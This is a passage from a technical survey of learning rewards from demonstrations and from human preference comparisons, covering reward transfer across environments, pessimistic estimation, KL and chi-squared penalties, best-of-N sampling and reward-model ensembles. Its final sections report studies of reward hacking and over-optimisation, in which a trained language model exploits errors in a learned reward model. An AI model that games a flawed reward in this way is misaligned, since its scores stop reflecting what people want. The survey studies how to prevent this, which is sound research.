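source episodes. The factor $A$, the number of actions, enters because the proof counts every state and action that $\pi'$ might visit. A policy with one action per state visits at most $HS$ entries, so for such a policy the same proof works without that factor. For Reward Learning with Exploration, the requirement is of order

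$$SA\,C^{\mathsf{tran}}\left(\frac{H^4\log\mathcal N+H\,C^{\mathsf{tran}}}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^2\eta}{\epsilon}\right),$$

again only for the extremely small tolerances that its source guarantee needs.

Two corollaries then bound the loss of a plan made in the target by $\epsilon+\epsilon'+2\bar\epsilon$, as in the source, and the direct proof again replaces $2\bar\epsilon$ with $\bar\epsilon$. However, a suitable reference policy is harder to find in the target. The expert could always serve as the reference policy in the source because it was optimal there under every feasible reward, but it may perform poorly in the target, in which case the source data must cover a better policy.

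### Shaping terms that no longer cancel

The corollaries measure loss under the exact reward for the chosen pair $(V,A)$. That reward depends on the source environment's transition probabilities, so the choice of $V$ now matters in a way it did not before.

Write $PV_{h+1}(s,a)$ for the average of $V_{h+1}$ at the next state in the source, and $P'V_{h+1}(s,a)$ for the average in the target. The exact reward is $V_h-PV_{h+1}$ minus the charge for non-expert actions. Adding and subtracting $P'V_{h+1}$ gives

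$$r_h=\big(V_h-P'V_{h+1}\big)+\big(P'V_{h+1}-PV_{h+1}\big)-A_h\mathbf 1_h.$$

In the target, the first bracket adds up to $V_1(s_1)$ for every policy, just as $V_h-PV_{h+1}$ did in the source. The second bracket is left over. The value of a policy in the target is therefore

$$V_1(s_1)+\mathbb E_{P',\pi}\Big[\sum_{h}(P'-P)V_{h+1}(s_h,a_h)\Big]-\mathbb E_{P',\pi}\Big[\sum_h A_h\mathbf 1_h\Big].$$

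The middle term is the shaping residue, which rewards policies for reaching states with a high $V$ more often than they would under the source dynamics. This derivation follows from the definitions and is not in the paper.

A cleaning robot that can be on a dry or a wet floor illustrates the effect. It starts on the dry floor and takes two steps. Going left keeps it on the dry floor. In the source environment, going right leads to the wet floor half the time. Being on the wet floor at step 2 earns −1 and everything else earns 0, so the expert goes left at step 1. At step 2 the action doesn't affect the reward, and the expert takes both actions.

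Without this information, the learner sets $V=1$ for the wet floor at step 2, $V=0$ elsewhere, and a disadvantage of 0.2 for going right. The learned reward is then −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7 for going right and 1 for being on the wet floor. In the target environment, going right always leads to the wet floor.

| First action | Expert's own reward, source | Learned reward, source | Expert's own reward, target | Learned reward, target |
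|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.3 |

In the source environment, the learned reward leads to the correct plan. In the target environment, the planner goes right and loses 1, the largest possible loss, under the expert's own reward. The residue for going right is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is larger than the charge of 0.2. The learned reward has no estimation error, so both conditions hold with zero tolerance, and the plan loses nothing under the exact version of the chosen reward.

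The floor $\alpha$ under the disadvantages, which made planning safe in the source, gives weaker protection here. Let $\kappa$ be the largest size of $(P'-P)V_{h+1}$ at any entry, and $z$ the plan's loss under the chosen reward. Comparing the plan with the expert's policy in the target shows that the plan takes at most

$$\frac{z+2(H-1)\kappa}{\alpha}$$

non-expert actions per episode on average. The learner can make $\kappa$ zero by giving all states the same $V$ at each step. But planning with such a reward amounts to copying the expert, as with $V=0$. If left and right exchange their effects in the target, such a planner still goes left, ends up on the wet floor and loses 1.

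Earlier work avoided this difficulty by assuming that every reward feasible in the source is also feasible for the expert in the target. Zhao and colleagues note that many practical problems may satisfy this only approximately. The assumption is very strong. With $A=0$, both $V$ and $-V$ give feasible rewards in the source. If $V$ is nonzero at only one step, the target's expert can be optimal under both rewards only if the residue in each state is the same for every action. This must hold for every such $V$, so the change in dynamics must alter the next-state probabilities by the same amounts for all actions in a state. A change that affects only the right-hand route violates this condition.

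### Experts whose mistakes reveal the reward

The learner chose the wrong $V$ because an optimal expert shows only which action is best. An expert who sometimes takes worse actions, as in the Boltzmann model, also reveals how much worse those actions are. Work on transfer usually assumes a related model, entropy regularisation, in which the expert maximises total reward plus a bonus for randomness. A temperature sets the size of the bonus.

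In the cleaning robot's source environment, the learner would find that going right is worth 0.5 less than going left. Let $g$ be the reward for going right and $w$ the reward on the wet floor, with the other rewards fixed at 0. The demonstrations then imply $g+0.5w=-0.5$. The expert's reward, with $g=0$ and $w=-1$, satisfies this equation, but so does the reward with $g=-1$ and $w=1$, which differs from the expert's by a shaping term.

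Demonstrations from an environment where going right always leads to the wet floor add a second equation, $g+w=-1$, which leaves $g=0$ and $w=-1$ as the only solution. But the two environments must differ enough that small measurement errors don't greatly change the solution. If going right in the second environment led to the wet floor with probability 0.51, an error of 0.005 in each measured gap could make the estimate of $w$ wrong by 1.

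If the learner knows the experts' policies exactly, as earlier results assumed, it can identify the reward up to a constant from two environments whenever a certain matrix has high enough rank. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) showed in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this yes-or-no rank test is not enough with finite data.

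The counterexample has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first source, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, plus a small $\beta$ if the agent takes action 0 in state 0. Actions hardly matter in either source, so both experts act almost at random, and a reward with the opposite sign fits their behavior almost as well as the true one. The two sources still pass the rank test for every positive $\beta$.

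In a third environment, the agent can never leave state 1, and it can remain in state 0 only by taking action 0 there. A planner with the reversed reward mostly stays in state 0 and loses about 4.81, where total discounted reward can't exceed 10. (The printed formula for this environment has state 1 where state 0 is needed. As printed, the loss would be about 1.1.)

### Measuring how different two environments are

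Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines or planes to higher dimensions. For each environment, the possible shaping terms form a subspace of the space of rewards. With discounting, a constant reward is a shaping term in every environment, so the first angle between two such subspaces is always zero. The second angle, $\theta_2$, is small if some non-constant shaping term in one environment is almost a shaping term in the other.

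Suppose both experts have suboptimality at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the learned reward. In any target environment, the loss of the best policy for the learned reward is then at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the regulariser and the problem. (This $\eta$ is unrelated to the one in the sample sizes above.) The values include the bonus for randomness.

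In a simple picture of the proof, each expert confines the learned reward to a narrow strip around the true reward and its shaped versions. Two strips crossing at an angle $\theta$ overlap in a diamond, and the distance from its center to its farthest corners is the strips' half-width divided by $\sin(\theta/2)$. The loss grows with the square of that distance, so halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large.

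With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards up to 1 and a temperature of 1, the multiplier on $\hat\varepsilon$ is about $4\times10^{14}$, before multiplying by factors for the number of states, the spread of rewards, the least-visited state and the angle. Using a regulariser based on Tsallis entropy instead reduces this to about $5.5\times10^8$. These constants come from worst-case sufficient conditions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far they can be improved.

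With a single expert, the guarantee covers only targets close to the source. The bound on the loss is

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two candidate rewards and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between source and target. The second term measures how far a source shaping term can be from cancelling in the target, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. A useful pair of sources therefore has a large second angle between them, while a safe target for one source has a small largest angle from it.

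The theory was tested on a gridworld where wind pushes the agent one extra square with probability $\beta$. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The learner received between a thousand and a million demonstrations, then used the learned reward to plan in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the meanings of the actions shifted. Stronger wind during the demonstrations increased the second angle, and the learned rewards then transferred better to both new environments.

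### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration from a fixed list. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change and the expert's time is expensive, as in a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions.

Their method relies on the loss being roughly quadratic in the reward error. An entropy-regularised policy changes smoothly with the reward, and because the best policy maximises the objective, small changes to it lower the objective by almost nothing. If two actions have equal true rewards and their learned rewards differ by 0.1, the loss at a temperature of 1 is about 0.00125. If they differ by 0.01, the loss is a hundred times smaller.

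How steeply the loss rises depends on the environment and on the direction of the error. In the cleaning robot's source, changing $g$ by $-0.5$ and $w$ by 1 has no effect on behaviour. The steepness is therefore also a measure of information: if an error changes the expert's behaviour strongly, demonstrations will expose it quickly. The method uses this in two phases:

1. In a warm-up phase, it asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn until the estimated reward is reliable enough to guide the choice.
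2. In the active phase, it picks the environment that would reveal most in the directions where earlier demonstrations revealed least. It then updates the reward and repeats.

After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss in every environment on the list is at most of order $d_\star d_U/(nm)$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent reward directions that can be learned from the list, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also allows for noise in the demonstrations. The bound holds if the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and $m$ is not too large. The size of the list affects only the warm-up. If the learner instead keeps cycling through the list, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of $d_U$, so choosing environments actively gives a better bound when the list is long.

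The bound falls as $1/n$ because the loss is quadratic in the reward error, which falls as $1/\sqrt n$. The bound falls faster than the main term for Reward Learning with Pessimism.

For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term that does not shrink with more demonstrations. It covers reward directions that matter in the new environment but that demonstrations in the listed environments cannot reveal. If going right led to the wet floor exactly half the time in every listed environment, no number of demonstrations would separate $g$ from $w$. The list would have to include an environment where the two can be told apart.

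In one experiment, each list contained 100 random mazes with 49 squares and three goals. Without a warm-up, the active rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100, but the theorem does not cover this variant. The two-phase method matched its loss after about 60 demonstrations. The learner cannot compute the warm-up length in the theorem, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget, which their results suggest was too long.

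The active rule often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These mazes are informative because the expert wanders at random in them, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good.

Another experiment used random environments with 20 states and five actions. The table shows 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. In the first column, the environments on the list all differed from one another by about the same amount. In the second, some pairs differed more than others.

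| Method | Evenly different list | Unevenly different list |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows give reason for caution. A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy, even though the expert behaved exactly as the learner assumed. When all the listed environments revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well, so choosing among the environments brought no benefit.

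### Estimating the reward and the target values together

Often the learner has only demonstrations from one source environment and some recorded transitions from one target. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors pass from the source to the target. It selects the reward to transfer using an anchor, a convention that fixes the average reward of a chosen policy in each state. In a medical problem, for example, the learner may fix the reward for giving no treatment. If the anchor does not match the expert's own reward, the learner transfers a shaped version of that reward, and the shaping may not cancel in the target.

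The straightforward method estimates the reward in the source environment and then plans with it in the target environment. Its estimate of the target values contains three main errors. Two come from estimating the transition probabilities of the source and of the target. The third is the source residual, which is how far the fitted source values are from satisfying their own equation, for instance because the optimiser stopped early.

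The coupled method solves the source and target equations as one problem, which to first order removes the source residual from the target values. For example, with a single state and a discount factor of 0.9, a fitted source value that is 0.1 too high violates its equation by 0.01. Dividing 0.01 by 1 − 0.9 recovers the error of 0.1, and the combined equations subtract it. In practice, the cancellation is not exact because the correction also uses estimated transitions. Hao and colleagues add that the coupled method solves a larger problem and will not necessarily perform better on every finite dataset.

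The guarantee, much like the transferability coefficients, requires the source data to cover the states and actions that a good target policy visits. The bound on the squared value error falls as one over the square root of the amount of data, so the bound on the policy's loss falls only as one over the fourth root. Reducing the loss bound tenfold takes ten thousand times as much data.

The experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The target setting differed from the expert's in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The learner had 25,000 target episodes but only 2,500 expert episodes. At the lowest target temperature, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error of the state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. At the two higher temperatures, the policy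 loss fell from 0.0595 to 0.0570 and from 0.0554 to 0.0546.

Better value estimates therefore barely improved the plan. One likely reason is that an error shared by all actions in a state changes the state's value but not the choice between the actions. A second version of the coupled method also suggests that estimation errors can have little effect on the plan. Its reward error was 18.6, more than three times the straightforward method's 5.6, yet its policy lost 0.168, the same as the first version's.

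### What each assumption makes possible

| Method | Assumed about the expert | Source of data | Reward that the guarantee concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | optimal | one source that covers a good target policy | exact version of the chosen reward |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | known form of randomness | two sufficiently different sources | expert's own, in any target |
| Villin and colleagues | known temperature, linear reward | sources chosen from a list | expert's own, with a bias outside the list |
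| Hao and colleagues | known temperature | one source, one target, an anchor | expert's own, if the anchor is right |

If the learner identifies the reward up to a constant, monotonicity is unnecessary, because closeness on every policy then holds in every environment. The guarantee also applies to the reward people care about. Identifying the reward this way requires a detailed model of how the expert makes mistakes, and either sources that are different enough or an anchor from outside the data.

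Monotonicity is a weaker requirement, and it can limit the loss under the expert's own reward in a target environment even when the learner hasn't identified that reward. This argument follows from the two conditions and isn't a result from these papers. If each entry in a reward table is set to the lowest reward that the evidence allows, and the expert's own reward is among the candidates, the table never exceeds the expert's reward, whatever the dynamics. The loss in the target is then at most the amount by which the table undervalues the best target policy, plus the planner's tolerance.

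For the cleaning robot, suppose the learner is given only that the expert is optimal in the source and that going left and being on the dry floor both earn 0. Going right and being on the wet floor could each earn as little as −1, so the learner assigns −1 to both. In the target where going right always leads to the wet floor, the planner goes left. The table gives the exact value of that policy, so the loss is guaranteed to be zero. With the mistaken choice of $V$, the loss in the same target was 1.

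If left and right swap effects, the best policy goes right and stays dry. The table gives this policy a value of −1 instead of 0, which ties it with going left onto the wet floor. The learner could therefore go left and lose 1, which the guarantee allows. A learner who had identified $g=0$ and $w=-1$ from two sources would go right and lose nothing. Caution protects the plan when a good target policy uses only rewards that the learner knows well. When every good policy depends on an unknown reward, the learner needs demonstrations from a second environment or knowledge from outside the data.

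## Reward models trained on preferences and other learned objectives

Developers also plan with a learned reward when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and the developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. An optimiser then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly.

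In this setting the language model is a policy, the prompt is a state and the whole answer is a single action, so the horizon is one step. The four-step proof still applies, and its weaker form requires only that the learned reward does not undervalue some good policy by much and does not overvalue the policy that the optimiser returns. No expert supplies the good policy here, so the usual candidates are the model before preference training (the reference model) and any better policy whose answers the comparisons cover.

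### Scores need a baseline

Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt. A reward difference of 0.3 means that the person picks the better answer 57% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

Only differences matter in this formula. If we add any number $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$, all the choice probabilities stay the same, and so does the optimiser's choice. But the constant decides whether the learned reward is below the true one, so monotonicity has no meaning until someone fixes it. One way is to choose a baseline distribution $\mu$ of answers for each prompt and require

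$$\hat r(x,y)\;\le\;r(x,y)-\mathbb E_{y'\sim\mu}\big[r(x,y')\big]\quad\text{for every answer }y.$$

The right-hand side is the true reward with a constant subtracted for each prompt, so the guarantee is unaffected.

The choice of baseline affects how large the penalties must be. Suppose the three actions from the one-step example, with true rewards 0.8, 0.5 and −1, are answers A, B and C to one prompt. People have compared A with B many times but never compared either with C. The learner's constraints are that A's reward exceeds B's by between 0.27 and 0.37 and that all rewards lie between −1 and 1.

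| Answer | True reward minus B's | Lowest possible | True reward minus C's | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.8 | −1.73 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −2 |
| C | −1.5 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of lowest values are monotone relative to their baselines. With B as the baseline, the planner picks A and loses nothing, but with C as the baseline, it picks C and loses 1.8, because C is then the only answer without uncertainty. The baseline should therefore be an answer that appears in many comparisons.

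### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) worked this out for linear rewards, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. The $d$ features $\phi$ are known and might come from the last hidden layer of a language model. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the set of weights that makes the recorded choices most probable.

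These weights are accurate only in directions that the comparisons have tested. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $zz^\top$ over the data, where $z$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in a comparison. When $\Sigma$ is invertible, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)}\;\le\; f,\qquad f\;\text{of order}\;\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

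where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible reward differences. If differences can be as large as 1, $\gamma$ is about 0.2. If they can be as large as 5, it is about 0.0066, and the same accuracy takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons. When one answer almost always wins, each comparison reveals little about the size of the gap.

The pessimistic version gives each policy the lowest value that any weights within this error bound would give it. With $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the average features of the policy's answers and $v$ for the features of a baseline, this is

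$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta\;-\;f\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

The penalty is large if the policy's answers differ from the baseline in a way that few comparisons tested. If the error bound holds, $\hat J(\pi)$ never exceeds the policy's true value relative to the baseline, and the returned policy loses at most twice the optimal policy's penalty. The weights that give the lowest value differ between policies, so $\hat J$ generally doesn't come from a single reward function, but the proof requires only a lower bound on the returned policy's value.

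In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them tests only the second feature. The penalty on the first answer has no upper limit without a baseline, but the square root in the penalty is at most 1 when the second answer is the baseline. They recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

They also built a problem where plain maximum likelihood fails however much data it has. The problem has one prompt with four answers. Of the $n$ comparisons, one is between B and C, and the rest are between A and B. The table uses $n=1{,}000$ and C as the baseline, and assumes that the second weight has been learned correctly, as 0.1, from the many comparisons of A with B.

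| Answer | Features | True reward | Learned reward if B beats C | Penalty divided by f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 31.6 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | 31.6 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

B is worse than C but still wins their single comparison 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood sets the first weight to its largest permitted value, and the planner picks A, for a loss of 1. The expected loss is therefore about 0.27 on a large dataset, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it. The published theorem gives a weaker lower bound of 0.1.

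The pessimistic learner avoids A and B whenever the error bound holds, because their scores are at most −0.9 and −1, while C scores 0. It returns D once it has enough data, and before that it may return C, which loses only 0.1. Although nobody compared D with anything, the learner can score it because D differs from C in exactly the way that A differs from B. The result therefore depends heavily on having the right features.

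The formula for $\hat J$ does not apply directly to neural networks. For rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound with a term that remains even with unlimited data.

### Confidence sets for general reward models

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to reward functions of any form, including rewards for whole episodes:

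1. Fit a reward function by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well.
3. Score each policy by its smallest advantage over the baseline under any of these functions.
4. Return the policy with the highest score.

The loss relative to any policy that the data cover falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If the true reward is in the set, the returned policy is also at least as good as the baseline, which could be the policy that collected the data. This is because the baseline's advantage over itself is zero under every reward function, so the returned policy has a score of at least zero.

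Covering whole episodes takes much more data than covering single steps. Suppose the recorded policy takes the target policy's action half the time at each of 20 steps. The usual step-by-step coverage coefficient is only 2, but the full sequence of target actions appears about once in a million episodes. Zhan and colleagues prove that good step-by-step coverage may not be enough when people compare whole episodes. In some problems, every method has a loss that doesn't shrink with more data, even if the reward is a sum over steps.

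They describe the last step of their method as "computationally hard in general". When the reward model is a neural network, each candidate policy needs its own search for the worst reward among all networks that fit the comparisons. If this search stops early, the policy's score may be too high. The policy search will then favour policies for which the reward search fell short of the worst reward.

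Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty for disagreeing with the maximum-likelihood model in place of the strict limit on how well a reward must fit. Their algorithm repeatedly finds a reward and transition model unfavourable to the current policy, then improves the policy under them. The loss bound includes a factor for how badly these transition models fit on states that intermediate policies visit, so data covering one good policy aren't enough to make the bound small. This problem doesn't arise for language models, because their transitions are known, with each next state being the text so far plus the new token. On eight simulated robot tasks with human comparisons, they report results competitive with the best existing methods.

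All these methods assume that people choose according to a known formula. Kim and colleagues avoid this assumption by turning each comparison into a linear inequality on the reward. Their guarantee for this case covers how well the reward predicts new comparisons. Because it concerns accuracy on typical pairs, it does not limit how much the reward overvalues an unusual answer.

### Penalties for leaving the reference model

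A cheaper safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Developers usually subtract $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own answers. The best policy for the penalised objective satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

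The KL penalty is meant to guard against answers that the reward model overvalues. If the comparisons come from the reference model's answers, the reward model is probably accurate on those answers and less accurate on others. Zhu and colleagues offered their analysis as a reason to use such penalties. But *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL penalty is too weak.

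The reason is that the penalty grows slowly. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the reward model over the reference model's answers. If an answer has probability $p$ under the reference model, the reward model's error on it can be as large as $\epsilon/\sqrt p$, but the penalty for moving all probability to that answer is only $\beta\ln(1/p)$.

For example, suppose the reference model's answers are worth 0.5 and are scored correctly, except that one in a million is worthless but scores 1. Then $\epsilon=0.001$. With $\beta=0.025$, the penalised optimum gives the worthless answer 99.8% of the time and loses almost 0.5 in true value. Doubling $\beta$ reduces the frequency of the worthless answer to 2%, but also makes it harder for the policy to move towards answers that really are better.

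Huang, Zhan and colleagues penalise a different quantity, the average ratio

$$C^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant and a factor of 2. It also measures how well the reference model's answers cover the policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model misjudges a policy's value by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, and for any $\beta>0$,

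$$\epsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}C^\pi+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

So if the optimiser subtracts $\tfrac\beta2C^\pi$, the penalised value of any policy exceeds its true value by at most $\epsilon^2/(2\beta)$, which is approximate monotonicity for whole policies. The penalised value of a good reference policy $\pi$ is below its true value by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}+\tfrac\beta2C^\pi$. Adding the two bounds and choosing $\beta=\epsilon/\sqrt{C^\pi}$ limits the loss relative to $\pi$ to $2\epsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. This derivation gives explicit constants for a bound that the papers prove up to a constant.

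In the one-in-a-million example, the chi-squared penalty with $\beta=0.025$ raises the worthless answer's probability from 0.000001 to only 0.000021. The largest possible increase in an answer's probability grows linearly with $1/\beta$ under this penalty, but exponentially under the KL penalty.

They also added the chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, by changing one line of the method. The loss bound for the new method is of order $\sqrt{C^\pi/n}$, with a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Getting this rate requires knowing $C^\pi$ when choosing $\beta$. With a standard choice of $\beta$ that ignores $C^\pi$, the $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ in the bound becomes $C^\pi$.

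Distance from the reference model is a good guide to error only if the answers that annotators compared came from that model. If developers reuse a reward model with a different language model, keeping the policy close to the new model may not keep it where the scores are accurate. Penalizing distance also does not correct errors on common answers. If every annotator prefers longer answers regardless of quality, the reward model will overvalue length even where it has the most data.

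### Whether a KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, argue that a learner with a KL penalty needs neither optimism nor pessimism. Their method fits a reward by maximum likelihood and returns the policy that is optimal for that reward under the KL penalty, with no adjustment for uncertainty. They prove that the number of comparisons needed for a loss of $\epsilon$ (now a tolerance) grows as $1/\epsilon$, whereas earlier bounds without a KL penalty grow as $1/\epsilon^2$. In the online setting, the total loss over $T$ rounds grows as $\log T$. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already reached this $\log T$ rate with an optimistic method.

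Their argument relies on accuracy on every candidate policy instead of monotonicity. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta=1/\beta$, every KL-penalised optimum gives each answer between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under the reference model. Data that cover the reference model therefore cover all candidates to some degree, so the planner cannot move far beyond what the data cover.

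That protection requires far more comparisons as the penalty gets weaker. The number of comparisons in their offline theorem is proportional to $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$, which is about 120 for $\eta=1$ and $8\times10^{10}$ for $\eta=10$. The theorem also counts the KL penalty as part of the objective. If people care only about the reward, the loss relative to a policy $\pi$ can be larger by up to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})/\eta$. For example, if the best answer has a probability of 1% under the reference model, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of 4.6. Guaranteeing an extra loss below 0.1 then requires $\eta$ to be about 46, which raises the comparison factor above $10^{42}$.

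Wu and colleagues ran simulations with $\eta=1$, six actions and online data collection. The unadjusted method had only slightly more total loss than optimistic methods. At $\eta=1$, the optimum never gives an answer more than 2.7 times its original probability, so there is little room for over-optimisation. The result holds for strong penalties, but it doesn't support leaving out pessimism when the penalty is weak and the comparisons are fixed in advance.

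### Choosing among sampled answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed what happens as $N$ grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for rewards between 0 and 1 their bound on the loss relative to a policy $\pi$ is

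$$\frac{C^\pi}{N}+\epsilon\sqrt N,$$

where $\epsilon^2$ is again the mean squared error of the reward model. The first term is the risk that none of the samples is good, and it falls with $N$. The second comes from overvaluation. No answer can become more than $N$ times as likely as before, so the coverage number of the best-of-N policy is at most $N$. They prove that the loss really does grow like $\epsilon\sqrt N$ on some problems.

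Keeping $N$ small is therefore a crude form of caution. In the one-in-a-million example, the worthless answer appears 0.1% of the time among 1,000 samples and 63% of the time among a million, and it is selected whenever it appears. With $C^\pi=10$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the simplified bound reaches its minimum of about 0.04 near $N=740$. The best rate any method can achieve, $\epsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, is about 0.003 for these values.

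Their alternative gives the sampler the chi-squared penalty:

1. Draw $N$ answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the weights $\max\{0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1.
3. Draw new answers one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first accepted answer, or one further draw if $N$ answers have been rejected.

An answer with a very high score is more likely to be accepted, but it is not guaranteed to be chosen. $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is, and a larger $N$ only makes the sampling more accurate, so the guarantee no longer gets worse as $N$ grows. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the method matches the best possible rate up to a constant. In the same example, it would need about 3,000 samples.

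The benefit of drawing more samples is also limited. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a model in which true rewards are linear and normally distributed over the sampled answers. Even a perfect selector choosing from $N$ samples gains, on average, at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations over a random answer. With a thousand samples, the average gain is about 3.2 standard deviations. The paper proves that suitable pessimistic selection beats best-of-N in this model.

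### Ensembles and shared errors

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points. A worst-case ensemble gives each answer the lowest of the models' scores. An uncertainty-weighted ensemble takes the average score and subtracts a multiple of the variance. Both are meant to achieve monotonicity, and the worst-case version does so if, for each answer, at least one model's score is not too high.

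The models need a common baseline before anyone can compare their scores. Suppose an ensemble picks the answer whose lowest score is highest. Model 1 scores a baseline answer at 0, answer A at 1 and answer B at 3, while model 2 scores them at 10, 12 and 9. The lowest raw scores are 1 for A and 3 for B, both from model 1, so model 2 has no influence and the ensemble picks B. If we first subtract each model's baseline score, the lowest scores are 1 for A and −1 for B, and the ensemble picks A.

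Shared errors are a more serious problem. If each of five models overvalues a strange answer with probability 1/2, independently of the others, all five overvalue about 3% of strange answers. An optimiser that searches a thousand strange answers will still find about 31 that all five overvalue. If the models' errors have a common cause, all five may overvalue the same half of the answers. Their scores then agree, so the variance penalty almost disappears.

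*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported that cautious ensembles practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling and improved performance by up to 70%. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward, but don't eliminate it, because all the models can make similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members differed in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning.

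### Experiments on over-optimised reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scored the policies optimised against those smaller models. As optimisation continued, the large model's score first rose and then fell. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the score reached at a given distance from the starting policy.

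Huang, Block and colleagues found the same pattern when sampling answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where software can check the final answer. They used a public reward model with several language models. As $N$ grew, the scores of the answers chosen by best-of-N kept rising, but their accuracy rose and then declined. With the pessimistic sampler, the scores levelled off and accuracy did not decline. This experiment is closer to a direct test of overvaluation than most, because it compares the learned score with correctness.

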